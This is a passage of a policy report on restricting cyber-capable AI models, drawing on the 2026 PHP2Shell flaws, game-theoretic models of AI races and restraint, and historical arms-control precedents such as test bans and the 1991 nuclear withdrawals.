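- If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, defenders and adversaries start together and the average is 3 months.
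- If it restricts the model and the restriction holds, the average falls to about 1.8 months.
- If it restricts the model but adversaries have an equal one from the first day, the average rises to 5.5 months, because defenders of the uncovered half have to wait five months before they can begin.

On these invented figures, restriction is better if the chance of such an early failure is below about one in three. If the admitted defenders cover only a tenth of the flaws, that chance has to be below about one in twenty. Because the result depends heavily on coverage, there is good reason to admit the suppliers of widely shared software first, and to use scanning services like Claude Security, which increase coverage without handing over the model.

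The comparison is unfair to Saxe because it assumes that release gives adversaries full use of the model, which is true of open weights but not of a closed model whose developer blocks some adversaries. It also overstates the harm to excluded defenders, who can use public models while they wait for access.

Volunteer maintainers have a different problem, because a better scanner can leave them with even more to repair. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors who read every report and try to reproduce it before giving a verdict. Neither releasing a model widely nor restricting it would give them more time, but money might. In March 2026 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, provided $12.5 million to help maintainers assess and repair flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. TNW (2026) reports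 that Anthropic's $35 million in credits will pay for patching, automated repair that other projects can copy, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Credits are most useful to a project that already has someone to review the patches.

### Black October

In the second half of October 2026, a series of critical flaws and break-ins became known online as "Black October". The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) linked the name to both AI-assisted discovery and a wave of reported incidents. AI's contribution varied between cases. The best-documented case is PHP2Shell.

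PHP is the programming language behind a large share of websites. PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a human developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, while fixing a problem from a security audit. Nobody could show how to exploit it, and the security team couldn't agree on a repair because each option risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

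On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, working in OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, reported a way to take over servers through the old problem. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz sent its own report on 24 August. In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, a software developer's account, Silcock (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon as the models the outside researchers used. AI therefore helped turn a theoretical worry into a practical attack. The timing also supports Anthropic's point about rediscovery, since three groups reported the same weakness within two weeks.

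The patch came out on 21 October, ten weeks after the first of these reports. Under Anthropic's new policy, a serious flaw would normally become public after 30 days, although the policy allows extensions for some difficult repairs. PHP's longer period of secrecy still ended in leaks. The flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online the day before the patch. According to Silcock, the foundation also blamed Calif for a leaked video of the exploit and the company Chainguard for publishing fixes six hours early. Silcock reports that attackers were already using the flaws when the patch appeared. People caused the leaks, but AI made them more dangerous because a hint can now be enough to build an exploit.

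The foundation confirmed that one flaw allowed a full takeover of a common type of server under default settings. Some sceptics thought the alarm was exaggerated because AI-written exploits often depend on unrealistic conditions, which is a sensible suspicion in general but did not apply to this flaw. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a later attack in which a suspected China-linked attacker used an AI-assisted method to take full control of 25 servers. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports a break-in at a European government body with "signs of agentic AI use", which leaves room for doubt about how much AI did there.

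The other famous flaw of that month was in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and review code. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that it affected 12 years of releases and could let an attacker run code without an account. The flaw appeared in the same wave, but that doesn't show that AI found it. Silcock's list for the week also includes Linux flaws that someone posted in the wrong group chat.

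PHP2Shell provides evidence for both sides of the access debate. Programmes for selected defenders helped expose the danger and gave the maintainers ten weeks to prepare a patch that the project had failed to produce in two years. But the foundation already had access to strong models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It lacked people and a way to reach decisions, and has since hired more staff and begun to let its security team decide by majority.

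### Lambert's reconsideration

A few weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released as an open-weight model in April. By the time he wrote, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 had, in his view, reached similar ability, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of disaster. He thought an open Mythos would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden change.

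This was a weaker test than it looked. Defenders had already spent months repairing software with Mythos when GLM-5.3 appeared, so the restriction that Lambert thought unnecessary may have been partly responsible for the calm. The head start probably doesn't explain all of the calm, because the rate of patching was low. Intruders who steal information also try to stay hidden, and a month is a short time in which to find evidence of them.

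*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) returned to the claim on 30 October. Lambert still mostly stood by it but was "nervous about it", and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry handles software. Lambert added that the disorder had so far mainly affected people who run large digital products, and that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a Firefox user's computer, but an attacker would still have to get the victim to visit it.

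Lambert was partly answering people who had warned of much worse, including Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin later gave a 50/50 chance that its abilities had been overstated.

October's events can't settle the disagreement about open weights. The models that Silcock connects with the discovery of PHP2Shell are closed, and defenders were using them. Once the flaws had leaked, attackers needed only a model that could build an exploit from the clues, and several open-weight models could probably do that by then.

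## What does theory predict when one side holds back?

So far, this report has assumed that the developer's actions don't affect when adversaries catch up. But a rival company or state can react to restraint. It may slow down because the other side did, or speed up because it sees an opening. Political scientists and economists have studied such choices for decades, mostly in relation to weapons. Their theories apply to rivals that watch one another and expect to keep competing. They apply poorly to criminal gangs, which have nothing to offer in return for restraint.

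### Jervis's four cases

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asks why states that only want to keep what they have still end up in arms races. He gives the example of Britain before the First World War. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy of that size could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain saw it as a weapon of attack.

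The strength of this security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether states can tell each other's defensive forces from offensive ones. Together these give four cases:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others can't tell defence from offence | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A dilemma exists, but states can often find compatible policies |
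| Others can tell them apart | No dilemma, but attack is tempting; new offensive weapons give warning | Doubly stable |

Nuclear missiles show why it matters whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. A land-based missile can destroy a city in retaliation, or it can destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike. Each new one therefore threatens the rival, whatever its owner intends. Submarine-launched missiles are little use against other submarines, so one side can build more of them without endangering the other's ability to retaliate.

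A model that finds and exploits software flaws is more like a land-based missile, because it can be used for attack or defence and other states can't easily tell which is intended. If attackers also have the advantage, as the National Academies expect in the near term, dual-use AI belongs in the theory's doubly dangerous case. A foreign government that reads about Project Glasswing can't check that its members only repair software, and may know that NATO reportedly has access.

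This classification is open to dispute. The National Academies think AI may favour defenders later, which would move it to the second column. Some of the work also makes a rival safer, because a patch for Linux protects Chinese servers as well as American ones. But outsiders can see only the patches, not whether anyone kept some exploits for later. A rival will worry much less if it judges a programme by the repairs it publishes than if it judges it by what its model could do.

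Leaders' beliefs about technology matter as much as the technology itself. Jervis argues that the doubly stable case would have existed before 1914 if leaders had understood their weapons. Instead, they thought attack had a great advantage and prepared accordingly.

### Two games

Whether a side should hold back also depends on which outcome it wants most. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side most wants to race while the other holds back. The numbers below show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

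| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing instead of 3. If B races, A gets 1 by racing instead of 0. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. A side that holds back while the other races gets 0, the worst result.

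The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each is tempted to leave and chase a rabbit. In this game, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A trusts B to hold back, A should do the same. If B holds back with probability p, restraint gives A an average payoff of 5p and racing gives 3p + (1 − p), so A should hold back if p is above one third. If falling behind would be a catastrophe, worth −5 instead of 0, A needs to be more than 75% sure that B will hold back. Jervis thinks that fear of this outcome drives the security dilemma more than anything else.

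Much of the disagreement about AI races is about which game the players are in. People who argue that "if we don't build it, they will" are usually claiming that the players face a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, rejects that claim. The answer depends on how each side values winning a race that might end in disaster for everyone. Someone who thinks the winner gains lasting supremacy at little risk will see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who thinks a race would probably ruin the winner too will see a stag hunt.

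If both sides regard a mutual race as the worst outcome, the game becomes what theorists call chicken. Each should then hold back even if it expects the other to race. But this gives an advantage to a reckless side, which can get its way by convincing the other that it won't stop.

The prisoner's dilemma seems the closest fit for current hacking ability. A state with a stock of zero-days has an advantage over its rivals, and using them is unlikely to destroy that state.

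### How quickly must each side detect cheating?

Holding back can still make sense in a prisoner's dilemma if the same rivals face the choice repeatedly. Suppose each side holds back until it sees the other race, and then races for ever. The payoffs in each round are T = 5 for racing alone, R = 3 for mutual restraint, P = 1 for a mutual race and S = 0 for holding back alone. Each side values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Racing goes unseen for k rounds.

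1. Holding back for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ).
2. A cheat gets T in each of the first k rounds, worth T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ).
3. The cheat then gets P in every later round, worth δ^k × P/(1 − δ) today.
4. Restraint holds if the first amount is at least as large as the other two together. Multiplying everything by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ^k(T − P).
5. Rearranging gives δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

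With these payoffs, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If δ is 0.8, holding back for ever is worth 15 in total.

| Rounds before detection (k) | δ^k | Total from cheating | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 9.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.64 | 12.2 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.512 | 14.8 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.41 | 16.8 | No |

Verification therefore has to be quick enough that cheating leaves a side worse off, but it doesn't have to be immediate. An inspector who cuts the delay from four rounds to three makes restraint sustainable. The longest delay restraint can survive depends on the reward for racing alone and on how much each side values the future (δ). If the reward rises from 5 to 9, restraint survives a delay of only one round. If δ rises to 0.9 and the payoffs stay at their original values, it survives six.

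S doesn't appear in the condition because the cheat never receives it. The victim receives it k times, so a vulnerable state might refuse an arrangement even if it meets the condition. Jervis suggests using inspections and splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that neither side can lose much before it notices cheating.

The calculation also assumes that retaliation works. An AI company can use a new model internally for months before outsiders learn of it, and by then rivals may be unable to catch up. And if the punishment is permanent, a single false alarm ends restraint for good.

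### The case for moving first

These calculations start with both sides already holding back, but in a real contest one of them usually has to go first. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to do this called graduated reciprocation, which he described as "an arms race in reverse". One side takes a small step to reduce tension and invites the other to reply. Under Osgood's rules, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the side that starts should announce each step publicly before taking it, and take greater risks only as the rival responds. It should vary its steps, which can involve trade, science or culture as well as weapons, and keep taking them for a considerable time even if no reply comes.

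An AI developer could follow these rules by announcing that it will delay one release by a month, and offering a longer delay if a rival matches it. If none does, the developer loses a month of sales and can keep its next steps equally small. In the repeated game above, by contrast, a single round of racing ends restraint permanently.

A rival might still wonder whether the step is sincere. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that costly signals can settle this if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's later, two-round version of the model. In it, trustworthy players have stag-hunt preferences and untrustworthy players have prisoner's-dilemma preferences, but neither side knows which type it faces.

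Both kinds get 0 from mutual conflict and −1 from cooperating alone. A trustworthy player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other side, while an untrustworthy player gets 1 and 2. Let t be the chance that the other side is trustworthy, and let the first round's payoffs be α (alpha) times the second's. The first step is a clear signal if only trustworthy players want to take it:

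- A trustworthy player takes it if t(2α + 2) − (1 − t)α is at least tα. When t is below a half, this means that α is at most 2t/(1 − 2t).
- An untrustworthy player refuses if 2tα is at least t(α + 2) − (1 − t)α. This means that α is at least 2t.

If t is one third, a first step works when its stakes are between 0.67 and 2 times those of the main issue. If t is one tenth, the range shrinks to between 0.20 and 0.25 times. Some suitable first step always exists, as Kydd says, but two very distrustful rivals could easily choose one that is too small to prove anything or too large to risk.

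Yoder and Haynes tested this with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most when the first round's stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's theory predicts. Trustworthy players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. But when initial trust was low, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. The signals worked much less well than the theory predicted, even though the experiment was designed to favour cooperation. Governments have more time and advice than students, but also more to lose.

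One objection to holding back first is that rivals may see restraint as weakness. Jervis warns that a side that seems forced to cooperate invites further demands. Britain made a related mistake in the 1930s when it treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances. The objection is partly answered if the side holding back is visibly able to race, because it gives up more and so sends a stronger signal. Rivals learn much less from a delay that a company would have needed anyway, for example because it was short of computing power.

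Rivals may also fail to notice restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each permanently stop developing a dangerous technology, but learn of the other's decision only after a delay. During the delay, the firm that stops first loses profit to its rival, and the risk of disaster continues because the rival is still advancing. If the delay is too long, both may race for ever. If each firm also has too little trust that its rival is rational, this is the only possible outcome. A shorter delay doesn't always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

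### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

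A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team considers losing to another team as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Teams are therefore less careful when they have more rivals, when they dislike each other more, or when capability matters less to the result.

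Information usually makes matters worse. The figures below come from the model's formulas for μ = 2 and e = 1:

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A larger lead therefore allows more caution. If the leader is more careful than its lead allows, the second team gains by cutting its own precautions and overtaking.

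In the original model, the slightest advantage guarantees victory, and only the winner can cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) challenges both assumptions. If victory depends partly on luck, the original finding about information holds only when a small lead still nearly guarantees victory. Otherwise, public information is often safer than private information, because teams that find they are far apart compete less. If the losers' systems can also cause harm, the danger grows, partly because each team relies on the others' precautions.

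A newer paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), supports the finding about the number of teams. It studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. A company's decision to race is therefore weak evidence that it thinks the race is worth winning.

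### Models that allow a slowdown

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so none can slow down and see how the others respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

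At low risk, lasting restraint isn't stable, because either firm does better by racing. At intermediate risk, a race and mutual restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. At high risk, restraint remains stable but an unconditional race does not.

In one example, a firm with a small lead at intermediate risk slows to the pace of safety research and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows too, both remain safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has gained only a brief safe period and lost its lead, so its payoff is 0.3396, which is 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing. With the same figures, two firms that start level get 0.40 each from lasting restraint and about 0.34 from a race. Slowing alone is therefore a mistake against this rival, but the loss is small compared with what mutual restraint would bring.

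Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when each firm sees its rival's progress only after the rival deploys a model. At high risk, restraint can last however long this delay is, but at intermediate risk it lasts only if the delay is below a certain limit. If the risk is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety, this intermediate-risk condition has the same form as the one for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, follow their internal work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness usually adds to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, unlike theirs, can respond to what they learn, so openness deters cheating.

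*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states choosing whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. When both think a loss of control would be harmful enough, both pause. When they think it would be less harmful and neither is far ahead, both race. In some cases in between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. In others, the leader pauses because it fears disaster, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Holding back can therefore be in the leader's own interest even when it doesn't persuade its rival to do the same.

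The level of risk at which restraint becomes stable depends heavily on each model's assumptions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game in which two players commit to being always safe or always unsafe. If the maximum risk of disaster is below 51.5%, both choose to be unsafe. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, it is stable for both to be safe or for both to be unsafe, and above 92.1% both choose to be safe. A player who is safe alone gets a payoff of 5.4, compared with 59 if both are safe. These percentages are poor guides to policy, because few governments would wait for even odds of disaster before slowing down. But they illustrate how much danger players may accept when being safe alone leaves them so much worse off.

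### When restraint should last

These models make different assumptions, but taken together they suggest that one side's restraint is most likely to last under the following conditions:

1. The side that holds back can survive being cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see what a troublesome state would do, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not. A developer with a clear lead is similarly better placed to slow down than one whose rivals are level with it.
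2. The rival also prefers mutual restraint to winning alone, or expects the contest to continue long enough for retaliation to matter. A race with one decisive prize leaves no later rounds in which to punish a cheat.
3. Each side can detect cheating before it pays, and can still do something about it. For AI, this probably means seeing what companies build and use internally, because a public release may come months later.
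4. The first steps cost enough to be convincing but not so much that one unanswered step causes serious harm.
5. The number of rivals is small. Most of these models have only two, although *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that the real race may also include private companies and smaller states. Any one of them could undo the others' restraint by publishing an equal model.

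## What happened when states held back first?

Several times in the history of arms control, a state gave something up before its rival had promised to do the same. We can compare these cases by what the state gave up, how much that hurt it, whether the two sides could check on each other, and what the rival did.

| Who held back | What it gave up | Cost | Could the sides check? | What the rival did |
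|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Low | Yes | Signed a treaty within two months |
| United States, 1991 | Short-range nuclear weapons on land and at sea | Low | Hardly | Replied in eight days with similar cuts, not all of them confirmed |
| United States, 1969 | Biological weapons | Low | No | Signed a ban and secretly expanded its own programme |
| Soviet Union, 1985–87 | All nuclear tests | Considerable | Partly | Kept testing |
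| United States, 2022 | Tests that destroy satellites with missiles | Low | Yes | Russia and China stayed out, though many other states joined |

### The testing pause of 1958–61

An earlier pause in nuclear testing shaped what followed, though it isn't in the table because three states stopped together. In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain regularly tested nuclear weapons in the open air, and people around the world feared the radioactive fallout. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 of these tests between 1953 and 1958. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping on its own. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the others did too. All three carried out a last round of tests, and the pause began that autumn.

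Talks on a permanent ban then stalled over inspection. Scientists from both sides had agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere as small as one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But an underground test can look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit doubtful sites. The Soviet side at first insisted on what amounted to a veto over visits. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. A state may therefore refuse inspection to hide weakness rather than cheating, but its rival can't easily tell which it is hiding.

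Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. An official named Scoville estimated that the Soviet Union had probably been organising the new tests since the spring, according to *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a collection of American diplomatic records. He thought its weapon designers had obviously worked hard since 1958. The pause had stopped explosions, which outsiders could usually detect, but it had not stopped preparations for more tests.

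### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. This was a conditional commitment, which bound the United States only while other states also held back. It also resembled the public first step in Osgood's graduated reciprocation. On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

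Kennedy gave up little because underground testing could continue, although it was slower and more expensive. The ban was also much easier to check than a complete one, and leaving out underground tests removed most of the dispute over inspections. By the end of the earlier talks, Kennedy would have accepted as few as five or six inspections a year, while Khrushchev had offered two or three.

The speech's effect is harder to judge. The United States had proposed the same limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected it until the late spring of 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and the Soviet Union had fallen out with China, which opposed the treaty. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted to use the ban to isolate China. Khrushchev told Harriman it was the best speech by any president since Roosevelt,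 but that was the day after the two sides initialled the treaty, when he had good reason to be polite. Kennedy's announcement probably made it easier for Khrushchev to accept a deal that already suited him.

The treaty reduced fallout, but it did little to slow the arms race. Underground tests became routine, and France and China continued to test in the atmosphere for years.

### The withdrawals of 1991

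In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, the short-range kind meant for use on or near a battlefield. The United States would bring home about 1,000 artillery shells and 700 missile warheads from Europe and destroy them. It would also take nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush was prepared to make nearly all of the cuts even if the Soviet Union did nothing, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018).

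Bush had good reasons to act first. The Cold War was over, NATO allies were increasingly resisting new nuclear weapons on their soil, and the Senate had already voted against funding three of the missiles he cancelled. He was also worried about who controlled Soviet warheads after the failed coup in August 1991. If the Soviets reciprocated quickly, those warheads might be moved to safer places.

Gorbachev replied on 5 October, eight days after Bush's speech, with cuts that mostly matched the American ones. He had similar reasons, because many of the weapons were in republics about to become independent, which would be more willing to hand them over if Moscow promised to destroy them. Some of his other offers changed less than they appeared to. For example, he took strategic bombers off alert, but they weren't normally on alert.

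Bush went first, but Gorbachev deserves some of the credit. The National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents, points out that Bush's measures took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

Neither side could properly check what the other did. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, explain that the two presidents promised to cut certain shares of their weapons without saying how many they had. The two sides also disagreed about what "central storage" meant. The Americans expected warheads to go far from the bases where troops could use them. The Russians thought it was enough for a particular department of the defence ministry to control the warheads, even if they stayed on a naval base.

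Russia later said it had cut its tactical weapons by 75%. By an unofficial estimate, the Soviet Union had almost 22,000 in 1991, so such a cut would leave about 5,000. Nobody outside Russia could confirm either figure. In 2004 Moscow said it no longer considered itself bound by the promises, although it apparently continued to destroy warheads. In 2018 its foreign ministry said the promises still mattered.

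This was still a good result for the United States. Sokov and Potter estimate that the two sides together eliminated at least 25,000 tactical weapons, more than any treaty has achieved. Gorbachev had also proposed a binding treaty with inspections, but Washington wasn't ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed. A treaty might have prevented the later disputes, but both governments thought they didn't have time for one.

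### The hidden biological programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The Soviet Union then agreed to negotiate a worldwide ban, which it signed in April 1972. Britain's draft had included on-site checks, but the United States and the Soviet Union left them out of the final text. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, months before it signed the ban. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, not counting a large test site.

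American restraint probably didn't cause this. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, and the military usually wanted any new technology that the West had. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that leading biologists wanted money for genetic engineering and knew that the best way to get it was to promise weapons. He also lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret as a factor in the decision. A large civilian industry making medicines and food supplements provided cover.

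The United States may have weakened the effect of its own announcement. After November 1969, American agencies continued to send Moscow false messages through a double agent, claiming that the United States still had a secret weapons programme. The White House found out in early 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the messages had not affected the decision to cheat. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of his book with Zilinskas, reports that the messages may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. The Soviet archives that might settle this remain closed.

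Soviet weapon designers apparently also copied technical details from reports the United States had published, and one Soviet munition closely resembled an American design from a declassified document. In 2001 the US government moved to reclassify many of these documents, but it couldn't retrieve reports that had circulated for decades.

The West had little solid evidence of the programme until late 1989, about 18 years after the decision to expand it, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. In the repeated game described earlier, a delay of only a few rounds in detecting cheating is enough to make restraint fail. The Soviet cheating continued even after it was discovered. American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. President Yeltsin admitted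 it in 1992, but talks on inspecting Russia's military laboratories broke down in 1996.

### The Soviet test moratorium of 1985–87

The Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and asked the United States to join it, but the United States refused. When the Soviet government announced in December 1986 that the moratorium would end, it said the United States had carried out 24 tests since the moratorium began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Will End Freeze on Nuclear Arms Tests* (1986). A White House spokesman said that whether the Soviets tested was "their business".

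Washington refused, saying that a test ban would be hard to verify and that it needed tests to keep its weapons safe and effective. To address the first objection, Gorbachev offered in December 1985 to let American inspectors in if the United States joined the halt, as Time reported. This was a remarkable change from Khrushchev's position. But inspections could not have changed Washington's answer, because it wanted to continue testing whatever the Soviet Union did.

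The halt had real drawbacks for the Soviet Union. In August 1986 FBIS (1986), the US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, noted that Gorbachev was making unusual efforts to justify it to his own public. In December senior Soviet officials warned in a secret memo, the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), that a longer halt might harm the country's security. But the memo also partly supports the Americans who had dismissed the moratorium as propaganda. The officials valued the political gains and planned to keep them by testing about as often as before the halt. They also discussed which day of the week would bring the most press coverage.

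The Soviet government promised not to resume nuclear testing until the first American test of 1987, and it resumed that February. Gorbachev announced another one-year halt in October 1991. The United States stopped testing the following year, after Congress voted for a moratorium. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, so we can't conclude from the American decision that the original halt eventually worked.

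### The pledge not to destroy satellites

A missile that smashes a satellite leaves fragments that can damage other spacecraft for decades. China destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2007 missile test, creating more than 3,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. In April 2022, five months after Russia destroyed one of its own satellites, the United States promised not to carry out such tests.

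The United States gave up little by making the promise. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) points out that the country depends heavily on satellites and so benefits more than most from less debris. Since the Cold War, it hadn't said that it intended to deploy a missile made for destroying satellites, and the pledge doesn't rule out developing one. Other countries can also check whether the United States is keeping the promise because many of them track debris, as the State Department noted at the time (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*, 2022).

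By about 2025, 37 other countries had made the same promise, but most of them had never been able to destroy a satellite. Russia and China, which had that ability, had not joined by October 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics, and neither appears to have joined since. They have long preferred a treaty against placing weapons in space. The United States opposed their draft for years without offering an alternative, according to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*. In October 2026, Russia again called for binding promises not to place weapons in space, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026).

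By then the wider contest had worsened. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged that it was operating weapons in orbit, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). In December Russia told the United Nations that it would no longer report its military satellites, breaking an agreement some 50 years old (Gohd, *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*, 2026). The same week, Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) described a new phase of military rivalry in orbit.

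None of this necessarily breaks the 2022 pledge, which covers only missiles launched at satellites from the ground, sea or air. The United States hasn't destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008, although the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* notes that no American law requires this restraint. The pledge has probably made debris-creating tests more embarrassing, but it hasn't stopped states from building other weapons for use in space.

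### Offering a rival the same defence

In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. He later offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union. He argued that if both countries had a shield, neither would need to fear the other's missiles.

Soviet leaders saw the shield as an aid to attack. Suppose, for example, that each side has 1,000 warheads and the American shield can stop 90% of incoming warheads. If the Soviet Union fires everything, 100 warheads get through, enough to destroy the United States as a functioning country. But if the United States strikes first and destroys 900 Soviet warheads on the ground, the Soviet Union can fire only 100 in reply, and 10 get through. A shield that can't protect against a full attack may still protect against a weakened reply, which makes striking first more tempting.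 Reagan acknowledged in 1983 that a shield combined with offensive weapons could look aggressive.

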